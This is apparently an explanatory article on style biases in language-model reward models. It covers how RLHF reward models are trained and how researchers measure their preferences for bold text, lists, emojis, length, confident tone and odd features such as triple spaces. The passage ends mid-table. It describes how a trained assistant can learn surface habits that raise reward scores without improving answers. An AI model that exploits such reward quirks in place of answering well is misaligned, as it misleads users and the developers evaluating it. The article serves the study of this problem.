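# Formatting, tone and stylistic preferences in language-model reward models

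## What a reward model scores and when a style preference counts as a bias

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score estimating how much people would like the response. Developers of AI assistants use these scores during training because human readers could not keep up with the volume of text generated. Many reward models give higher scores for bold text, bulleted lists, a confident tone or certain familiar phrases even when these don't improve the answer, and some give lower scores for emojis or admissions of doubt. A *style bias* is a reward model's preference for or against such surface features when the quality of the answer is held fixed. These biases matter because an assistant trained on the scores can learn whatever habits raise them.

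### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained language model can do little more than continue a piece of text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built from that base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

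Most later training recipes descend from the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair consists of two answers and a label for the one the contractor preferred. The team fitted a reward model to these pairs, then trained the language model, called the *policy* in this role, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After this training, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT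 to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

The labels used to train reward models are noisy. The contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with roughly 70% accuracy. Developers have also handed much of the labelling to LLM judges, which are general language models instructed to pick the better of two responses. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined, has about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

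RLHF is now one of several training stages. When a program can check an answer, as with a maths problem, developers can train on the result. Reward models remain important for requests that no program can mark, such as advice, explanations and essays. Lambert describes the RLHF stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A reward model with no stylistic preferences would therefore miss much of what it is meant to learn, but it is difficult to say which of a reward model's stylistic preferences are mistakes.

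### From comparisons to scores

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

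Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose a correct answer in plain prose scores 2.0 and a wrong one scores 1.0. The gap of 1.0 gives a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the correct answer. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.31; if it disagrees, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly. Now suppose the reward model adds 1.5 points for bullet points, and the wrong answer has them. Its score rises to 2.5, with no indication that 1.5 of those points came from formatting, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the correct answer falls to 38%.

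Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter. Adding the same constant to every response's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a style bias shows up only in comparisons between responses. The loss also doesn't depend on why people prefer a response. If they pick the bulleted version in 62% of otherwise equal pairs, the loss is smallest when the reward model scores that version about 0.49 higher, whether people chose it because a list is easier to follow or because it looks more thorough.

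Developers put the preferences to use in several ways:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to each prompt and reinforces them according to how far each one's score lies above or below the group's average.
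- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on preference pairs.
- Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Under PPO, GRPO and best-of-n sampling, a point for formatting is worth exactly as much as a point for accuracy.

### Scalar models, generative models and LLM judges

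The formulas above use a *scalar* reward model. In the design described in *RRC* (2026), a pretrained language model processes the prompt and response together, and a final linear layer converts its internal representation into one number. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) write this in *BiasReducer* as $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the representation (a long list of numbers), $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Any information the representation holds about correctness, length or tone goes into the same weighted sum.

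A *generative* reward model writes a judgement before giving a verdict, and some versions also end with a numerical score. Developers train it for the task, whereas an LLM judge is an off-the-shelf model working from a prompt. Usage varies. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts LLM judges as the most common kind of generative reward model, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the two. The latter also notes that scalar models are efficient to run but do not explain why one response won.

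Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RightDiff* that written reasons don't necessarily protect a reward model against style bias. If training rewards a generative model only for naming the right winner, the model can learn that length or formatting predicts the winner and then write a plausible criterion to fit. Its verdict can be correct even though it was based on length or formatting rather than the stated criterion.

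### Why style is hard to separate from quality

Lambert presents two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. The other has headings, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day and a closing rule in bold. It also contains more advice, including morning light and a fixed waking time. A reader who prefers the second answer may be responding to the layout or to the extra content, but the label records only which answer they chose.

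The value of a feature also depends on the request. Numbered steps help someone changing a tyre, who has to keep looking away from the page. In an argument, the same layout can obscure how a conclusion follows from its premises. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) describe the bias towards lists as a preference that persists even when prose would suit the question better. Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule, treating length and decorative formatting as immaterial unless the prompt specifically asks for them. This rule is easy to apply, but it can discount useful formatting, since someone changing a tyre probably wouldn't think to ask for numbered steps.

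With confidence, the right preference depends on whether the answer is true. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order in which a reward model that is capable at a task should rank four answers:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect}).$$

A hedge is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". It should slightly lower the score of a correct answer, because the reader loses a clear statement, and raise the score of a wrong one, because the reader gets a warning. A reward model that always favours the direct version therefore ranks correct answers properly but wrong answers in the reverse order. Avoiding that error requires some ability to tell true answers from false ones, so it is harder than ignoring bold text.

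*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a feature of a response as *spurious* if learning its value tells you nothing more about the response's true quality once you know the prompt and all the other features. The definition is hard to apply because nobody observes true quality directly, and many scoring rules explain the same set of human choices equally well. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not settle which rule is right. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the collection of responses. Where longer answers tend to contain more information, length can count as relevant even though padding an answer would add nothing.

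### Agreement with readers and indifference to style

Researchers use two standards to decide whether a style preference is a bias. One is agreement with human readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. For each feature, they then collected three human judgements on each of 100 such pairs and took the majority view. By this standard, a reward model's preference for lists is not a bias if the model chooses the list about as often as people do, and on the same pairs.

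The other standard is that a reward model should be indifferent to style. Zhang and colleagues removed a pattern such as bold text from responses that contained it, which gave them two versions that differed only in that pattern. They expect an unbiased reward model to favour the formatted version about 50% of the time. Fein and colleagues tie indifference to correctness, so making a correct answer to a school maths problem wordier should not change how often a reward model ranks it above an incorrect one.

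The same behaviour can count as a bias under one standard but not the other. In the experiments of Bharadwaj and colleagues, models preferred the structured version of a response to the plain one 89.5% of the time, which is a very large bias under the indifference standard's 50% baseline. Yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate of the study's five features, because the readers mostly preferred the structured version too. A reward model that split evenly between the two versions would meet the indifference standard but disagree with the readers on about half the pairs.

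The choice of standard also changes which reward models score well. Liu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of comparisons. The first was the hard portion of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the correct answer is written in a plainer style than the incorrect one, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The second came from the votes of people comparing chatbots on the Arena platform, in cases where style conflicts with the vote. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B and InternLM2-7B scored similarly on RM-Bench, at 60% and 58%, but scored 23% and 51% on the human votes, where guessing would give 50%. A good score on one kind of test is therefore poor evidence of a good score on the other.

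Neither standard is safe to use alone. Agreement with readers cannot reveal a weakness that the readers share, such as a liking for confident but false answers. Zhang and colleagues list human evaluators among the judges with format biases. This standard also depends on people who may spend only a few minutes on each pair. Indifference treats useful layout and decoration alike, and the version tied to correctness needs questions with checkable answers, which excludes much of what people ask assistants to write. Readers' preferences seem the better guide for layout, since it exists to help them, but expressions of certainty have to be judged first by whether the answer is true.

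### Length as the first case

Length was the first of these preferences to be widely studied. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found it while training a model to summarise Reddit posts. They had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. On a set of long-form questions, the resulting policy beat the model it started from in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for a policy trained on a real reward model. Language models judged the comparisons and may themselves favour long answers, but this cannot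 fully explain the result, because keeping the longest of eight ordinary samples gave even longer answers and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues also allow that length may be legitimate to reward, since a longer answer can be more informative. Developers have since curated their training data against the preference, in some cases too thoroughly. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model still favours wordy answers, while several newer ones penalise them and can rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

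## How style preferences are measured

Longer or formatted answers often have more content too, so their win rate can't measure a style preference. The simplest remedy is a statistical correction to existing human votes. Other methods control more tightly what differs between two answers, either by editing the responses or by building test sets in which the better answer has the plainer style.

### Regression on human votes

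Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry rule, but gives each language model a single strength instead of scoring every response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to the calculation. When model A meets model B, the adjusted rule is

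$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists in Markdown, the plain-text notation that chat interfaces turn into formatting. Each difference is relative to the total, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, before a final normalisation. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the rule means finding the strengths and weights that make the recorded votes most probable.

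LMSYS published the weights for three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins 50.5%. The weight for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, because longer answers tend to have more lists and most of the apparent advantage of lists came from the answers' length. Although these weights are modest, adjusting for them dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose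 from 16th to 10th.

The weights do not isolate the effect of style. As LMSYS point out, working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The regression has a term for each model's average strength but none for the quality of a particular answer, so when a model wins with an unusually thorough reply, the regression attributes some of the win to length. The weights also describe human preferences, so to apply the method to a reward model, a researcher could replace the votes with the reward model's choices on the same pairs and compare the two sets of weights.

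*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the account by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang now on Arena's site, uses the same four features. A later extension from Arena adds the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labels on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. A positive tone kept its advantage when the regression left out formatting, but Arena acknowledges that cheerful answers may also be better answers. Arena still publishes a style-controlled ranking of text models, and its staff updated the data after a user, andreferretti, pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025)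 describes a competing leaderboard that also controls for style.

### Counterfactual pairs

Editing a response gives much more control than running a regression, and the simplest edit is a deletion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, deleted bold text to make pairs of responses with and without it. They started from seven open-weight models' answers to Chatbot Arena prompts and made 200 pairs per pattern. They then calculated how often a reward model scored the original above the edited version, counting a tie as half a win.

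Deleting a feature to test its effect works best when the feature is purely decorative. Removing the asterisks that mark bold text leaves every word in place, but removing a link can take away information the reader needed. The test also needs enough pairs to detect a slight preference. With 200 pairs, a reward model with no preference could still favor one version in anywhere from about 43% to 57% of them by chance, so a test of that size can establish only a strong preference.

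Features such as jargon or vagueness can't simply be deleted, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the response. The rewriter may also correct a typing error, smooth a clumsy sentence or substitute its own favourite words. If the original competes against the rewrite, the reward model may be responding to any of these changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by using RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a protocol from Reber and colleagues that rewrites twice:

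1. A language model rewrites the original response to strengthen the feature.
2. It then rewrites the result to take the feature out again.
3. The reward model scores the two rewrites, and the original plays no further part.

Both versions now contain the rewriter's incidental changes, so much of the effect of those changes should cancel. The cancellation is imperfect because one version was rewritten once and the other twice.

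Three measures are common for pairs of this kind. Let $y_i^+$ be the version of response $i$ with more of the feature, $y_i^-$ the version with less, and

$$\Delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)$$

the difference between their scores. The *skew rate* is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0].$$

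The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority. If $h_i$ is 1 when most people prefer $y_i^+$ and 0 when they prefer $y_i^-$, then

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

The *average reward difference* is the mean of the $\Delta_i$, which keeps the size of each preference as well as its direction.

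Here is an invented set of ten pairs, each comparing a list with the same content in prose:

| Pair | List score minus prose score | Reward model prefers | Most people prefer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | list | list | |
| 2 | +0.4 | list | prose | yes |
| 3 | +0.8 | list | list | |
| 4 | −0.5 | prose | list | yes |
| 5 | +1.1 | list | prose | yes |
| 6 | +0.5 | list | list | |
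| 7 | −2.6 | prose | prose | |
| 8 | +0.2 | list | list | |
| 9 | +0.9 | list | prose | yes |
| 10 | −3.0 | prose | prose | |

The reward model prefers the list in seven of the ten pairs, so its skew rate is 70%. The human majority prefers it in five. They disagree on pairs 2, 4, 5 and 9, so the miscalibration rate is 40%. The skew rates differ by only 20 points because people prefer the list in pair 4 and the reward model doesn't, which offsets one of the three opposite disagreements.

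In this example, two large penalties outweigh seven small bonuses, so the average reward difference is −0.1, which suggests a slight preference for prose. Which measure matters more depends on the use, because a skew rate describes which response wins each comparison, while a training method such as GRPO also responds to the size of the gap. Reward differences are hard to compare between models because one reward model may spread its scores much more widely than another.

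Choosing at random would produce a miscalibration rate of 50%, and Bharadwaj and colleagues measured 39.4% across their five features. Even a reward model that always matched the public's preference would not reach zero, because the test compares it with the majority vote of only three people. If each person has a 75% chance of choosing the version that most of the public would choose, their majority vote matches the public 84% of the time, and the ideal model would show 16% miscalibration. Under that assumption, the rate of about 15% for structured responses mentioned earlier is roughly the best this test could record.

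### Tests that set style against content

Counterfactual pairs measure a preference when the content is equal. They do not reveal whether the preference is strong enough to make a reward model choose a worse answer. RM-Bench tests this by crossing style with correctness. For each prompt it has a preferred and a rejected answer, both in three styles: short, longer in plain text, and longer with Markdown. Comparing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine cells:

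| Preferred answer | Rejected: short | Rejected: longer | Rejected: longer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Longer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Longer with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The score for each level is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. A reward model that ignored style would score equally well at all three levels. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven unmodified reward models, whose scores fell from 84–92% on Easy to 68–76% on Normal and 34–54% on Hard. Six of the seven were built on Llama 3.1 8B, and their ranking on Hard was the exact reverse of their ranking on Easy. The model with the best Easy score, 91.9%, had the worst Hard score, 33.9%, although its Normal score was close to the others'. Much of the variation on Easy and Hard therefore reflects how heavily each model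 weighs style rather than how well it recognises a good answer.

Hard scores can mislead when reported alone, because a reward model can raise them by favouring plain answers regardless of content. Sun and colleagues tried one crude edit that produced 81.5% on Hard, but 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal.

Liu and colleagues used the Hard cells alongside their own test, Arena-StyleConflict, which they drew from a public set of 140,000 human votes. They kept single-turn English conversations that did not involve code and where the voter picked a clear winner. A pair counted as a style conflict if the voter preferred the shorter response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. They sampled 1,000 of these pairs and did not rewrite the responses. Because the two responses may have equal amounts of Markdown, or none, the test is mainly about length.

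The table gives the accuracy of the five reward models before any correction, with separate figures for the chat and safety portions of RM-Bench-Hard.

| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard, overall | Chat | Safety | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60% | 32% | 84% | 23% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 49% | 33% | 94% | 36% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 45% | 17% | 79% | 20% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58% | 19% | 77% | 51% |
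| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 51% | 30% | 90% | 34% |

Reward models with overall scores near 50%, about what guessing would produce, performed very differently on chat and safety prompts. On chat prompts, they chose the longer or more formatted wrong answer 67% to 83% of the time. On safety prompts, they mostly chose correctly despite the style, perhaps because the difference between refusing and complying is much more obvious than a factual error. An overall score therefore depends a good deal on the mixture of prompts.

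Arena-StyleConflict is harder to interpret because it includes only pairs in which the voter chose the shorter response. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. Suppose that 62% of people prefer the longer response to a certain kind of question. The longer response is then the best prediction for every such pair, but the test includes only pairs judged by voters from the other 38%, so a reward model that always made the best prediction would score zero on them. A score of 20% shows that a reward model rarely agrees with people who chose the shorter response, but it doesn't show that the model gives length more weight than people in general do. That would require a matching set of pairs in which the longer response won, and RM-Bench includes its Easy cells for this purpose.

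### Automated search

All these methods require someone to name the feature in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models look for features that nobody had proposed. The search aims for a high $R(A)$, the average difference in reward between responses with and without feature $A$, and a low $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the response with the feature. A feature counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaces human raters, who would be too expensive to consult at every step.

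The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory:

1. Language models write user prompts on the topic. Several open-weight models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention bias, so that it will not simply list the biases already known from the literature.
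3. GPT-5 mini rewrites responses to produce versions with and without each feature, and the reward model and the judge compare them.
4. The program keeps the candidates nearest the Pareto frontier, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives at once.
5. A language model writes variations on the survivors, and the program tests these in the same way.

The topics are narrow because a reward model may favor a style for some requests and not others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model Wang and colleagues studied, showed almost no average preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts but a strong one when users asked for how-to guides.

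One line of the search began with a typing error in a sampled answer about politics. The reward model penalised the first candidate, "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", by 0.40 points on average. A variation, repeated words, scored even lower. Extra spaces between words came next and gained 0.91 points, although the judge preferred the version with the extra spaces in only 22% of pairs. The final version, triple spaces, gained 0.41 points, and the judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs. A search for high scores alone would not have made this last change, which reduced the reward but made the judge's disapproval much stronger.

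Because a search over many candidates will turn up some by luck, Wang and colleagues tested the surviving features on prompts that the search had not used, with three rewriters from different companies: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. A feature passed if it met both conditions with statistical significance after a correction for the number of candidates. The researchers then removed duplicates and kept only the features that seemed undesirable to them, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge on a final set of unseen prompts, with a stricter significance threshold.

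Ten candidates succeeded on fresh data, which is good evidence that the preferences are real. It is less certain that they are all faults. Wang and colleagues regard their findings as clearly undesirable to people and expect the choice of judge to matter little. That is convincing for triple spaces, but the ten also include suggesting a mental health professional to someone who believes a conspiracy theory if the subject is causing distress, and many readers might approve of that.

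### Rewriters, judges and labels

Even a careful rewrite can change more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length test with a sentence about exercise improving heart health, strengthening muscles and reducing stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, recommends 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and says people "may experience" the benefits. A reward model that preferred it could be responding to the extra detail, the technical vocabulary or the more cautious wording rather than the length. Rewriting twice doesn't solve this, because the second rewrite removes these additions along with the extra length.

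Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to make minimal edits and steered the search away from features that would require large ones. They also used three rewriters, which guards against the quirks of any one of them. Using several rewriters helps less when an unintended change is almost unavoidable, as when a rewriter has to lengthen an answer without adding content. Results for bold text and emojis are therefore more reliable than results for length, jargon or vagueness.

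LLM judges also have style biases. When Zhang and colleagues gave their deletion pairs to GPT-4 Turbo, it preferred the version with the pattern 76% to 90% of the time for each of the six patterns they tested, including emojis and exclamation marks. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. An automated search for features on which the reward model and the judge disagree will miss any bias they share, such as one both acquired from similar training data. $J(A)$ stays above 0.5 for such a feature, so the search discards it, however strong the bias.

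The labels in reward-model benchmarks can also contain style cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for these cues in RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark with six subsets. GPT-4o read examples from a subset without their labels and proposed surface patterns as short tests, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. A program then ran the tests on the whole subset and kept a pattern only if its link with the chosen or rejected label was statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

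Five of the six subsets had such patterns. In the Focus subset, the odds of rejection were 6.4 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones, and 6.1 times as high for responses with more than three bullet points. In Factuality, Markdown headers were associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 2.8. In Math, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was also associated with the chosen response, with an odds ratio of 22.7. Only the subset on following precise instructions had none among the 95 candidate patterns.

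Some of these cues are legitimate. Apologetic wording strongly predicts the chosen response in the Safety subset, where the right response to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and refusals tend to be apologetic. Ravuru and Srivastava also did not test any reward models on RewardBench 2, and a cue in the labels may not influence a model's choices. In their experiments with two older text classifiers, a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier's predictions. Still, the cues give reward models a way to score well without judging content. A model that favours headers has an advantage on the Factuality questions, and one that penalises long, bulleted answers has an advantage on Focus.

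## How reward models score bold text, lists, headers and emojis

Most reward models in published tests score responses higher when they contain bold text. The effect of emojis varies widely between models, and the effect of lists depends heavily on what the user asked for. There is much less evidence on headers and tables.

### Seven models from 2024

Zhang and colleagues released their deletion test in 2024 and published it in 2025. They tested seven models. GPT-4 Turbo served as an LLM judge. Skywork-Critic, a generative model trained to compare responses, and Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B both read the two responses together. FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM score one response at a time. Zephyr is a chat assistant trained with DPO, and its score for a response is based on how much that training raised the response's probability.

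The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. An affirmative opening is a word such as "Sure" at the start of the answer.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90 | 76 | 87 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99 | 89 | 97 | 78 | 75 | 85 |
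| Pairwise-model | 97 | 94 | 71 | 64 | 85 | 48 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 51 | 55 | 35 | 27 | 29 |
| FsfairX | 96 | 69 | 15 | 29 | 65 | 60 |
| OffsetBias | 78 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 31 |
| Zephyr | 38 | 50 or 82 | 27 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

Six of the seven models favoured bold text, five of them in about 90% of pairs or more. Preference for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. The three models that read both responses together all favoured emojis. Of the four that score responses separately, three penalised emojis and the fourth, ArmoRM, was close to neutral. Seven models are too few to show that this difference in design is responsible, since their training data also differed. Zephyr has two figures for lists because the paper reports 50% in its summary of results and 82% in its breakdown of wins and losses.

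A preference rate near 50% can have different causes. Pairwise-model tied on affirmative openings in 70.5% of pairs, so it had no preference most of the time. ArmoRM never tied on lists, but preferred the list in 50.5% of pairs and the plain version in 49.5%. This could mean that the gaps were all tiny or that large gaps in both directions cancelled out.

Comparisons without matched pairs can even get the direction of a preference wrong. In the deletion test, FsfairX scored the version without exclamation marks higher in 71.5% of pairs. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead split a benchmark by which response had more exclamation marks. FsfairX was correct 91% of the time when the better response had more of them and 71% when it had fewer, which would suggest the opposite preference. The two halves of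 the benchmark probably contain different kinds of question. The same split for bold text is even less informative, because accuracies of exactly 67% and 100% suggest that one half contained only a handful of pairs.

### A newer model on two kinds of prompt

Wang and colleagues measured how much each feature changes the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they tested it. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 synthetic requests for guides to everyday tasks. They instructed their three rewriters to keep the length, tone, facts and all other formatting the same.

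The table gives the average reward differences and the preference rates they imply under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Feature | Mixed prompts: gap | Implied preference | How-to prompts: gap | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | 60% | +1.04 | 74% |
| Italics | −0.60 | 35% | −0.74 | 32% |
| List | +0.02 | 50% | +2.30 | 91% |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 | 27% | −0.64 | 35% |
| Link | −0.84 | 30% | −0.10 | 48% |
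| Affirmative opening | −0.48 | 38% | −0.86 | 30% |
| Emoji | −2.20 | 10% | −1.48 | 19% |

These percentages are illustrations for a pair with exactly the average gap. Real gaps vary a lot, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the win rates from 2024. The margin of error for emojis is ±0.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 points if each prompt supplied one pair per rewriter. If the gaps also followed a bell curve, the version with emojis would outscore the version without them in roughly a quarter of pairs.

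Skywork's scores partly match those of FsfairX, which also rewarded bold text and penalised emojis and exclamation marks. The two differ on links, which FsfairX rewarded and Skywork penalised on mixed prompts. Some of the emoji penalty may come from the method, because the rewriters in this test had to add emojis to answers where they may not have belonged. The 2024 test instead removed emojis that a chatbot had used.

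Bold gains points and italics lose them, even though both add emphasis and their Markdown differs by only one asterisk on each side of the phrase. A general preference for or against emphasis would not explain this. Bold is far more common in chatbot answers, so the reward model may have learned that good answers tend to contain it.

The gap for lists changed most between the two sets of prompts. On mixed prompts it averaged almost zero, but the margin of error of ±0.14 implies a standard deviation of nearly 3 points under the same assumption as before, so gaps of two or three points in either direction must have been common. Large bonuses on some requests could have offset large penalties on others.

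The pattern is partly sensible, since a reward model should favour lists more for a how-to guide than for a question about politics. The size of the bonus is harder to defend, because 2.30 points is correct only if about 91% of people would choose the list when the content is the same. Wang and colleagues did not ask people, so we can't tell from their data whether the bonus is too large.

### The objection that people like lists too

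If a reward model is judged by how well it agrees with readers, its preference for lists may be a correctly learned human taste rather than a bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found little disagreement over structure (about 15%, alongside a skew rate of 89.5%), which partly supports this objection. The human majority also chose the structured version about as often as the models did, so the experiment contradicts any claim that reward models favor structure much more than people do.

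But a preference can be right on average and wrong for a given prompt. When readers want structure in nearly nine pairs out of ten, a model can agree with them most of the time without recognising the exceptions. The published rates are enough to estimate how well the reward models did on those exceptions. If readers and models each preferred the structured version in 89.5 of 100 pairs and disagreed in 15, the pairs divide like this:

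| | Readers prefer structured | Readers prefer plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model prefers structured** | 82 | 7.5 |
| **Reward model prefers plain** | 7.5 | 3 |

Readers preferred the plain version in about ten pairs, and the reward models agreed with them in only three of those. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report a more exact disagreement rate of 12.6%, which would raise the three to about four. Either way, the models chose the structured version in most of the pairs where readers preferred the plain one. A rule that always chose the structured version would have disagreed with readers in only 10.5% of pairs, fewer than the reward models did. The counts are small, but they support the reply more than the objection.

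The size of the preference matters as well as its direction. Individual raters agreed with the majority about 81% of the time on these pairs. If that rate was the same whichever version won, a single reader would choose the structured version about 74% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1 points. A reward model that added 3 points for structure would have the same win rate as one that added 1.1, but would let structure outweigh much larger differences in content.

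The test may also overstate how much people like structure. Raters had instructions to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", and the two versions differed in little except layout. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that isolating a feature may make it more noticeable. Readers have more to weigh up in ordinary use, and Arena's voters gave lists only a slight advantage once the regression included length. The test also used short, single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, which probably suit lists better than requests for letters or essays would.

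The paper probably misprints the instruction used to produce the plain versions. The printed instruction is to remove agreeable language, with no mention of structure, and is identical to the one for the study's flattery test. If the team had used it, both versions would have kept their structure, and a preference of 89.5% would be hard to explain.

The objection therefore holds for many short factual questions, where readers do want structure. But it is still a flaw in a reward model to favour a list when the reader would prefer prose.

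### Triple spaces between words

Wang and colleagues found that putting three spaces between words raised the Skywork model's score on new questions about politics by 1.00 to 1.27 points on average, depending on the rewriter, but the LLM judge preferred the triple-spaced version in about 2% of pairs. The extra spaces leave the wording unchanged and make the text harder to read, so the higher score can't reflect better content or a more useful layout.

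They then tried the same edit on all 20 of their topics, with 240 comparisons for each. These are some of the results:

| Type of request | Average change in score |
|---|---|
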